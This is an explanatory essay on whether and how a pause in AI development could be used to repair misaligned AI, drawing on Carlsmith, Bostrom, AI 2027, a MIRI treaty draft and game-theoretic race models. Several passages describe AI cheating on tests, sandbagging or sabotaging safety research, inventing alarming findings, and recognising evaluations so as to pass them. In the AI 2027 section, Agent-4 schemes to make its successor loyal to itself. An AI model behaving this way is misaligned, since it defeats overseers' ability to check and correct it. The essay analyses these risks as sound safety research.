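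Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first, then using it to find better ways to evaluate the rest of the research. An enormous AI workforce could test whether people judge a question better when AI breaks it into smaller ones. It could study how honesty on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, or try to read a model's motives from its internal workings. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first expert-level AI researchers without major conceptual breakthroughs.

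Commercial pressure should also help solve evaluation problems, since companies want AI that can do biology or design products, and that work is hard to evaluate too. But the solutions might come too late in an intelligence explosion. Breaking questions into smaller ones might also fail when the work is far beyond the understanding of the people judging it. Carlsmith compares this to asking a huge team of ordinary online workers to assess a new result in string theory. If the AI were scheming, it could also sabotage the research or hold back its best work.

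Owen and Bye's experiment bears on Carlsmith's first step. The task provided plenty of experimental feedback, and the models used some of it to look for scores that were high by chance, but people caught them. This fits Carlsmith's view that humans can evaluate such research. It also suggests that humans will have to repeat much of the research, and a laboratory in a race may not want to wait for them to do so.

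### Training models to seek the truth

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (joshc, 2025) addresses the worry that AI trained by confused people will repeat their confusions more eloquently. It proposes rewarding a model for how it investigates a question instead of for reaching the grader's preferred conclusion. Graders would check whether the model changed its view in response to evidence and identified the important uncertainties. They would choose questions on which they had no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment.

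Developers would train several such models under slightly different conditions and have them debate important decisions. To test the method, developers could leave everything published after 2020 out of the training data and see whether the models rediscovered the main results of the following years. The advice would only have to be better than what people would have concluded on their own.

By the post's own account, this fails if a model is already badly misaligned. A model that mainly wants human approval would appear to seek the truth as long as that earned approval. So developers must first rule out such motives, and the models must then keep one another honest as the research becomes more complex.

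One critic replied that sloppy AI research is troublesome because it is subtly wrong and hard to distinguish from good work. The critic had found that correcting a model's mathematics could take longer than doing it from scratch. joshc answered that a model trained to look for subtle errors would find them, at least where people can recognise them. The critic also thought that most models would fall in a messy middle between earnest and conniving, with unsettled goals, and that a group of such models would not reliably correct itself. joshc replied that human institutions are messy too and tend to improve over time. The critic thought this comparison was weak because people know how humans go astray far better than how AI might.

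Another exchange under the post was about how much limited AI could help. One participant thought that AI that could do week-long technical tasks but had no interesting ideas of its own could speed up safety work five to ten times, if it was cheap and fast enough. A sceptic answered that such tasks would have to make up more than 90% of the work, and that real progress depends on somebody deeply understanding intelligence. Kwa's reasoning about coding supports the sceptic's figure for a tenfold speedup, since AI that did 90% of the work instantly would speed it up at most ten times.

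### Honest mistakes

Better motives would not solve the whole problem. In a comment under Greenblatt's post, Wei Dai suspected that AI that tries to solve alignment but isn't good enough might be a more serious danger than AI that doesn't try hard, because its failures are harder to notice. Models that cut corners do so even on fairly easy tasks, where users can see it and complain. If developers fixed that, AI might still fail on the hardest alignment problems while producing solutions that looked right to people and to itself.

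Recent results fit Dai's distinction. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, but Fable 5.2, which cheated about five times as often, did much better at Epoch's real work. The two sets of tasks were very different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a low cheating rate is a poor guide to the quality of an AI's research.

Greenblatt often asks a model directly whether it has finished. This can reveal a fault the model knows about. But an honest model that misunderstands a hard problem will say that everything is fine, and so will the copy that reviews its work if both make the same mistake.

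### Could sloppy work buy time?

Mallen mentions that poor work by AI might help by also slowing capabilities research, though less than it slows safety research, so that dangerous systems would arrive later. Anyone who expects AI to do the crucial safety research should regard sloppiness as a disaster. But for someone who expects humans to do it while AI development slows down, the extra time could matter more than the lost help from AI.

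Mallen adds that the benefit would have to outweigh the damage unreliable AI does to society's ability to work out what is true. The argument also fails if human researchers rely on AI for the difficult parts, because their research would then be worse even though they had more time for it.

Fixing the sloppiness could be dangerous too. The abilities an AI needs for vague, difficult research may be the same ones that set off an intelligence explosion. Mallen also thinks that reducing slop might make ambitious long-term misalignment more likely.

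Developers could still try to get a fitness-seeker to pursue better targets. Mallen suggests adding a small amount of very carefully graded safety research near the end of training. A fitness-seeker should respond quickly, since it mainly has to learn what now earns a reward. Developers could also tell it that they will base its rewards on later, better checks, perhaps done with the help of more capable AI. This works only if the model believes them, so they would need a record of describing its rewards honestly.

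### AI that advises people to stop

A system with good strategic judgement might recognize that nobody has solved alignment and recommend a pause, even if it couldn't solve alignment itself. joshc's AI advisers, for example, would answer questions such as whether to release a model, and they could say no. Carlsmith similarly suggests that even if AI never becomes good enough to solve alignment, its research might produce evidence that the problem is too hard for both humans and human-level AI, which could help persuade people to hold back.

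Strategic advice, however, is among the hardest work to check, and a fitness-seeker would recommend whatever its graders wanted to hear. A company racing its competitors might not reward advice to stop. But rewarding warnings encourages false ones, as Rosu and Wang saw when their auditing model learned to invent worrying findings.

An AI can support a warning with evidence that other people can test. For instance, it might show that a model that researchers deliberately made dangerous still passes a company's safety tests, and anyone with access could repeat the demonstration. No single experiment could show that a superintelligence will stay safe. AI advice in favour of a pause might therefore be easier to verify than AI advice against one, which gives people a reason to ask for it before they depend on AI for everything else. They would still have to act on the advice, and Greenblatt notes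 that even a great many alarms from AI might leave people in an obviously frightening situation with no way to resolve it.

### The failures that matter early

Most sloppy work does little lasting harm because somebody finds the fault and redoes the work. Greenblatt's half-finished program was a nuisance, and Epoch's designers could redraw a cluttered chart. A similar fault matters much more if people make an irreversible decision before they discover it. A study that wrongly clears a system for handoff could lead to such a decision, as could mistaken advice that a pause is unnecessary or has achieved its purpose. Faulty tools for checking AI are also dangerous, because later researchers will use them to decide what else to trust.

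These failures weaken premise 1, because a system far too weak to seize power can still write a study that misleads people. They also complicate the race between the first irreversible harm and the end of the critical risk period, because bad research can convince people that the period has ended when it hasn't. If a pause begins after such a study but before anyone has acted on it, people can repeat the experiments, but if it begins after handoff, they may have to rely on the same systems to check whether anything went wrong.

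## What would have to happen during a pause?

Even if everyone observes a pause for five years, a model that overstates its results at the start will still do so at the end unless somebody retrains, replaces or retires it.

### One fault, two endings

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote before Plan A, illustrates this with two endings that start from the same fault.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain rewarded it in training for success on difficult tasks but could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed and treating its other instructions as annoying constraints. OpenBrain has it design the next system, Agent-5, and Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

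An older model, Agent-3, detects that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. This would make sense if Agent-4 had been sabotaging those tasks. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

In one ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 as it had planned. According to a summary by the forum user stanislavkrym, the American and Chinese AI systems then take over. In the other ending, OpenBrain cuts Agent-4 off from the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate, finds more evidence against it, and replaces it with Safer-1, whose reasoning people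 can read.

The slowdown helps because people use it to replace the faulty system with one they can check. If OpenBrain had slowed down but left Agent-4 in charge of alignment research, Agent-4 would have had more time to carry out its plan.

The story also makes assumptions that favor the humans. According to the scenario's own notes, it is very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4. A follow-up, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), revisits the assumption that OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down, this time with two American competitors only a month behind.

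### Stopping training or limiting use

A pause might stop companies from training more capable models but let them deploy existing ones as widely as they like in offices, laboratories and armies. A stricter pause would also limit use, for example by keeping the strongest models in guarded data centres. Models in limited use have fewer chances to pick up and spread new goals, and people become less dependent on them. But researchers then get less help from the models in fixing alignment failures, and the public gets fewer benefits during the pause.

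A ban on all training would also prevent developers from fixing alignment failures, so the rules have to allow new models, such as Safer-1, that are safer but no more capable. Inspectors have to be able to distinguish these models from more capable ones.

Plan A allows a lot of AI training and use. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who helped write the plan, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Companies in several countries would keep building larger systems, but slowly. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo describes an economy that doubles roughly every year and in which only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. So for most of the plan's decade, AI would do nearly all the work while its development was slowed.

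### How long is it worth waiting?

Repairs take time, and about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might be able to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers when people alive today should want the surgery, and deliberately leaves out future generations.

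The simplest version offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch and *m*₁ the chance after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. If the yearly chance of dying stays constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by that chance. Without a launch, people can therefore expect *q*₀/*m*₀ years, adjusted for quality. If *x* is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching is better when

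(1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀

which is the same as

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. With no change in the quality of life, launching superintelligence would increase life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The 97% figure depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

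People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But about one person in 40 dies during that year, which lowers each person's 80% chance of reaching the long life by about 2 points. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, and the best wait is only about eight months.

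The table shows how long it is best to wait in other cases. The second column gives the risk at which waiting longer stops being worthwhile, under the same assumptions.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
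| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 50%, the longest wait is in the 10% row. Faster research makes the launch safe sooner. With much slower research, the ordinary deaths during each year of waiting outweigh the gain in safety, so people do best to launch at once and accept a 50% chance of extinction. For people who hope to wait out AI's faults, that is a bleak reason to keep a pause short. In the earlier hazard calculation, a pause without repair also gained nothing, but that calculation left out the cures people miss while they wait.

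Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by assuming that people care less about distant years, expect a better life after the launch, and value their thousandth year less than their fortieth. With all three changes and risk falling 10% a year, the best wait is 1.1 years if the starting risk is 20% and 8.4 years if it is 50%. These changes shift the results by months or a few years, but the general pattern stays the same.

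### Why the best pause may come late

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom divides the future into two phases. In the first, nobody can build the dangerous system yet, so researchers study weaker ones and have to guess which findings will carry over. In the second, the system exists and people choose how long to wait before releasing it. Researchers can test that system itself under tight confinement and perhaps use it to help with the research.

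Progress is fast at the start of the second phase, then slows in four stages. These figures come from one version of the model, and the remaining risk is calculated from them.

| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Share of original risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

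The first 16 months remove nearly half of the original risk, and the next five years remove only about another eighth of it. In this version, the best choice is to launch immediately if the starting risk is 1%, wait 3.6 months if it is 5%, wait 16 months if it is 20% or 50%, and wait 6.3 years if it is 80% or higher. Each wait ends exactly when a stage ends, so the results largely reflect the stage lengths that Bostrom chose.

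It is often best to hurry through the first phase and pause in the second ("swift to harbor, slow to berth", in Bostrom's words), because the burst comes only once the system exists.

The burst of progress is plausible for visible faults. If a system cheats on tests, researchers will learn more from studying that system than from theorising about it in advance. But a scheming system could sabotage the research it was helping with, as Agent-4 does, and some of the apparent progress would then be false. A scheming system would also be more dangerous to keep than the weaker systems people could have studied earlier. Bostrom's model uses a single number for the rate of safety progress and doesn't separately include the danger from the confined system, so it can't be used to weigh these possibilities against each other.

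*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also includes a version of its model with safety tests. Nobody knows the system's initial level of risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Developers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. They keep working while the results look bad and launch once the results look good enough, instead of setting a launch date in advance.

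With the same stages as before, the average pause is 1.4 years if the starting risk was really 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Across all seven levels of starting risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the third stage is twice as fast, testing instead shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk at launch. People are still better off in the model, because they spend less time waiting for a system that is probably safe.

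Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results. The tests must also be harder for a dangerous system to pass than for a safe one. A system that recognised the tests and was pursuing its own release might pass them all, and the developers would then release it sooner than if they had run no tests.

Medical advances made without superintelligence could justify a longer pause, because fewer people would die during it. If death rates fell to a level that gave a life expectancy of 1,400 years as soon as the second phase began, the best pause from a starting risk of 50% would grow from 16 months to 6.3 years. One critic objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are without superintelligence. Bostrom told another reader that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing, which he considered one more reason to pause late. That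 possibility is also a reason to keep medical AI running during a pause, even if other uses stop.

### Whose lives count?

These results change a great deal if future generations count. Extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay of a few years would harm them very little.

One commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the simpler waiting model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Expected lifespan fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the wait was at least 28 years in every case. So a fairly small concern for descendants lengthens a brief delay to a pause as long as Plan A's.

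Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers when deploying AGI would be best for humanity as a whole. The danger of waiting is that something else, such as a war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year, an invented figure, and safety research again cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk from AI is just under 1%. If that risk starts at 20%, this takes about 29 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish decision-makers would accept a higher one.

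*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites a paper from about two decades earlier in which Bostrom concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it cut the risk to humanity's existence by one percentage point.

Critics therefore objected strongly to the new paper's focus on people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the paper also misjudges what those people want. He thinks most people would be appalled to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and that they certainly wouldn't answer 95%, and probably not even 1%. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

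Jan Kulveit, who studies AI's effects on society, similarly objected that people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, and that the end of the world belongs in a separate analysis of humanity's survival. In the paper, Bostrom examines one part of a more complex moral view and does not endorse that part as the whole truth. He also said that working out the trade-offs could inform the choice, whoever makes it.

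Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Bostrom's assumptions settled the answer in advance. He argued that if only people alive now matter, and only AI can make them nearly immortal, then they should take enormous risks. Earlier generations, he added, could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already spend far more on current citizens than on people who don't exist yet. Habryka agreed but thought that caring less about future people was very different from not minding if humanity died out.

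Another critic pointed out that, under the 97% result, a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest very long lives. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous. Bostrom responded that the figure only marks where life expectancy stops rising, not that such a risk is acceptable.

The critics seem to have a strong case against using the paper to decide when to launch. Its account of progress is more useful, because even people who disagree completely about future generations can use it to ask how fast the risk is falling during a pause and whether anyone is measuring that.

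### Where should a developer stop?

A developer in a race has to worry about its rivals too. In a 2026 model based on Greenblatt's work with Julian Stastny and Larsen, a fairly responsible company leads by one to twelve months. A reckless competitor might cause a catastrophe, or the company's own AI might secretly be scheming and escape its control.

The company first decides how capable a system to build before it stops. It then divides the rest of its lead between testing the system and using it to address the outside danger, for example by researching alignment or negotiating with rivals and governments. The company also decides how closely people should check that work. A stronger system can do more, but it is also better at hiding its motives, and building it leaves less time for testing.

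Whether a company should stop at a weaker or a stronger system depends on how dangerous its rival is. As an invented example, suppose that stopping at the weaker system leaves a 30% chance of a catastrophe caused by the rival and a 5% chance of losing control, while the stronger system lowers the first risk to 15% but raises the second to 12%. The stronger system looks better, because the risks total about 27% rather than 35%. If the rival then agreed to take precautions that cut its danger to a fifth, the totals would be about 15% for the stronger system and 11% for the weaker one. An agreement with rivals therefore lets a company stop earlier, when it can check its system more reliably.

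Suppose there is no such agreement, a rival is three months from an intelligence explosion, and safety requires 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress. The work then has to go 100 to 500 times faster than normal. The model's author thinks this might be possible for a huge number of AI copies that think 50 times faster than people and never sleep. But if people had to check everything, the work would probably go only about ten times faster. Under this model, the company should therefore stop at roughly human-level reasoning, test the system, and then let it work with very little supervision. This more alarming choice amounts to an early handoff, and it would offer no protection if the tests had missed a schemer.

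A company that spends too much of its lead on testing may no longer have time to finish the work with its current system. It would then have to build a stronger one, which takes more time and needs more testing.

The author warns that the figure of 100 to 500 is an assumption. If the work only had to go ten times faster, people might be able to supervise it. The rival might also suffer a setback, or a government might intervene, but an early disaster would eliminate those chances. One reader suggested two more possibilities: a system whose goals go wrong only when it pursues them hard enough, and one too confused to have noticed that its goals conflict with people's. In both cases, better reasoning could make a tolerable system dangerous.

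The argument for an early handoff relies almost entirely on the deadline a rival imposes. A pause that binds everyone removes that deadline, so researchers can check the AI's work at their own pace. This may be the most valuable thing a pause provides for finding faults that are hard to see.

### Can people live with weak AI for a long time?

Developers might stop early enough that no system could seize power, and then stay at that level for decades. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how people could still lose control without a sudden takeover. AI would become very good at improving what people can measure, such as reported profits or the number of reported crimes, but less good at achieving what they actually want. Institutions would gradually come to rely on these measurements and become harder for people to correct.

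Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) broaden this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of America's national income has gone to labour for over a century, so most people have had money to spend, and businesses have had good reason to make what those people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even dictators some reason to keep the population healthy and educated. A harmful ideology can do only limited damage before it ruins the communities that spread it.

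AI could weaken all of these ties by doing the work instead. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose to one that didn't. Companies that grew rich this way could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for governments to protect human jobs. People might stay comfortable for a long time while losing influence, or they might eventually struggle to afford land and energy that AI-run businesses could use more profitably.

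This could happen without any AI seeking power, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that getting each system to do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a related danger, that people lose abilities they no longer practise because AI does their thinking for them. Repairing near-term alignment failures would not remove either danger, so people could come out of a long pause less able to decide what happens next, even if AI behaved well throughout.

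A pause would partly block gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this process and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Epoch's tests and the Remote Labor Index suggest that a great deal of work would still require people if progress stopped at the level of late 2026. Governments and businesses would therefore still need people, though companies would keep finding new uses for the models they had.

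People could still lose some influence during a pause. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams let AI steer their judgements and the teams still outperform everyone else, important work could drift away from human values even while humans are doing it.

Plan A stops much later, when so few people would have paid work that taxes on wages could no longer provide most of the government's income. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, compares a government in that position to states that are funded by oil and have less reason to look after their citizens. A long pause at that level could prevent AI from seizing power but still let people gradually lose their own.

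The loss would not necessarily be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegating decisions is usually harmless because people can change the rules or put someone else in charge. During a pause, a hospital could have its doctors regularly make diagnoses without AI, and a government could make sure its ministries still worked with the models switched off. Some safeguards have to come early. *Position* argues that governments should pass the tax on AI while they still depend on their citizens, because they may have little reason to later.

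## Could a pause last long enough?

A pause gives people time to repair AI only while it holds, and how long it can hold depends heavily on who has stopped.

### One leader or everyone

A developer or country that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety without a treaty or inspectors, but only until a rival catches up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the United States might gain about six months by pausing alone. If the United States and China paused together but did not make anyone else stop, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

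Six months is long enough to fix some problems, as OpenAI showed after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but probably too short to find out whether a model is scheming.

National regulation could make all the companies in one country slow down together. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, because governments already do something similar in other industries, such as certifying planes. An AI regulator could judge each company's evidence of safety without passing its secrets to competitors. But companies in other countries could carry on, so a pause of more than a year or two probably needs an international agreement.

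### What an agreement would involve

Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and either could veto its decisions. The coalition would set limits on AI training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
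| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous model, and because later methods will produce more capable models with the same amount of training. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

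To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. A cluster of 16 H100s takes about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly train a large model. For runs between the two limits, American and Chinese inspectors would be on site, and both would have to approve the run in writing.

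Data centres with more than 100,000 such chips are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find ones with about 10,000. Each government would have to find the smaller ones on its own territory, using sales records, reporting laws and interviews with the technicians who build them. A government could cheat by searching badly on purpose, so the draft adds surprise inspections, protection for whistleblowers and spying by each side. Chips that could securely report their own use would reduce the need for inspectors, but might take two to five years to develop.

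The agreement would also ban research aimed at making general AI models more capable. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview many of them. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually action to disrupt their projects.

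Scher and colleagues plan for a halt that could last decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and world leaders could always end a long halt early. One possible condition for ending it is that researchers have built a record of solving alignment problems over several years.

In November 2025 they believed the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it then, but warned that further progress could weaken it. They wanted progress to stop before anyone trained AI that could do much of AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Claude already seems to lead a sizeable share of Anthropic's research, so an agreement signed now would probably need stricter rules on use than the draft contains.

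### Algorithms that need fewer chips

A cap on computing power gets weaker as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. Carlsmith cites the same research, which found that the requirement halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

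Suppose the leading developers stop and a rogue project keeps working with a fraction of their computing power. If its methods improve at a constant rate, the time it needs to match them is

years = log(1 ÷ its share of their computing power) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Project with 10% of the computing power | Project with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
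| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 8 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The same arithmetic applies to the limits in the draft. If the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, then after about four years a one-week run on 16 chips would produce a model that originally required 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a training run. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were, which is their main reason for wanting to restrict research.

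More recent estimates differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models within two families of Meta's Llama and estimates the yearly gain at four to eight times, although one of its estimates has a plausible range of one to ten. It assumes the gain is the same for small and large training runs, because there was too little data to check.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that this assumption is wrong. At the scale of training common in 2023, it attributes 88% of the gains it could reconstruct to two changes. Developers switched to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If future improvements are similar, a hidden project with few chips will gain far less from new methods than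 the table implies.

This is encouraging for supporters of a pause, but the 88% figure depends on extrapolation, and the next big improvement might work well on a few chips. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar improvement during a pause could undermine the agreement before anyone could tighten it.

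Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause if fewer people work on capabilities and they have fewer chips for experiments, but AI that does AI research could speed it up again. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, but that restricting algorithms may prove too difficult for a pause to last decades. That seems about right on this evidence. Bostrom's model suggests that the early years of a late pause are the most valuable.

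### Secret projects and tired governments

Research on algorithms leaves fewer traces than a data centre. Carlsmith compares the problem to the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly violated with a huge programme for years because the treaty had no effective verification. A government could try to ensure that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden AI research, but the surveillance required would itself be frightening.

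Carlsmith also points out that if a pause is used for repair and development then resumes, somebody has to judge when the next system is safe enough to build. If an international body does this, American developers will have to show their methods to a staff that may include people working for China, and Chinese developers will have to show theirs to a staff that may include people working for the United States. Leaked secrets will help hidden projects catch up, which shortens the pause. Countries could avoid this by sharing their methods openly, but the leader would then give up its lead. They could also approve no new systems, but then the pause would have no planned end.

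Political support may fade too. Each year, voters would notice the new products and medical advances they were missing, but not the catastrophe the pause had prevented. A new leader could withdraw from an agreement a predecessor had signed. If evidence of a secret project emerged, governments would have to either try to stop it or abandon the agreement and race against it.

### Would rivals choose to stop?

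Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each should wait for the stag if the other is waiting, and go after a hare if the other has left.

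In Carlsmith's example, a country that rushes to superintelligence alone runs a 50% risk of human extinction. The risk is 60% if its rival gets there first and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, because that lowers the risk and gives it the better position if people survive. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

Whether that is enough to hold a country back depends on how much it dreads its rival's victory. Let a surviving world led by the country itself be worth 1, a surviving world led by its rival be worth *v*, and extinction be worth 0. Suppose that a world in which neither rushed is worth the average of the first two. If the rival is holding back, the country should do the same when

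0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 > 0.5

which is true when *v* is above about 0.11. Mutual restraint is therefore stable unless one side thinks a world led by the other would be worth less than about a ninth as much as a world it led itself. A government that regarded defeat as no better than extinction would rush, even with these numbers.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues analyse a similar choice in more detail in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Each of two countries either races or pauses. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if it wins, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of escaping control, which is ruinous for both countries. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers but acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain.

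They measure the cost of losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a cost of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable countries. A winner's advantage of 1 means the loser gets nothing.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
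|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (0.1) | Cost above 1.6 | Cost above 8.9 |
| 1 | Moderate (0.2) | Cost above 0.8 | Cost above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | Cost above 0.8 | Cost above 5.9 |

With the settings in the top row, two countries that put the cost below 1.6 will race. If they put it above 8.9, both will pause without needing to trust each other. In between, a mutual pause and a race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do. Inspections could matter most in this range, because they would give each country evidence that its rival had stopped.

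A large gap between the countries creates a different problem, because the one that is behind may not want to pause. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both raced or both paused. With the settings in the top row, the leader should pause whenever its rival does, however low the cost. The rival should join only if the cost is above 3.7, because racing while the leader pauses is its best chance of overtaking. A leader's willingness to pause could therefore tempt a rival that takes the danger less seriously to keep racing.

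The model shows that a pause can serve a country's own interests, but it leaves out much of what makes a pause hard to keep. It assumes that both countries agree on the danger, choose only once, and can't pick a slower and safer form of development. It also assumes that a pause carries no risk of losing control. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more countries, and they note that politicians facing an election may act against their country's long-term interests. A government that doesn't believe in the danger at all would race in any version of the model.

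### Could a pause backfire?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would probably do more harm than good. The Future of Life Institute had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so a halt would leave researchers testing their ideas on models from which they could learn little more. As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no comparable models to study and relied mostly on theory, with poor results.

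Later events partly support this argument. The cheating that Greenblatt documented and the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 appeared in models much more capable than GPT-4. If development had stopped in 2023, researchers could not have studied either. But the argument is weaker against a pause that begins now, because researchers already have plenty of capable, misbehaving models to study.

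Belrose also worried that progress would build up during a pause and then arrive all at once. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued, the same money would buy about 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause. Developers could then train far more capable models almost immediately, and might skip the range of capability best suited to safety research. The MIRI draft does not remove this danger, since it would track new chips but let manufacturers keep making them.

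Carlsmith proposes restraint at every new level of capability instead of a single pause followed by a renewed race. Developers could move up a level only after showing that it was safe, so the stored-up progress would come out gradually as long as the agreement held. If the agreement collapsed, developers could use all the stored-up progress at once.

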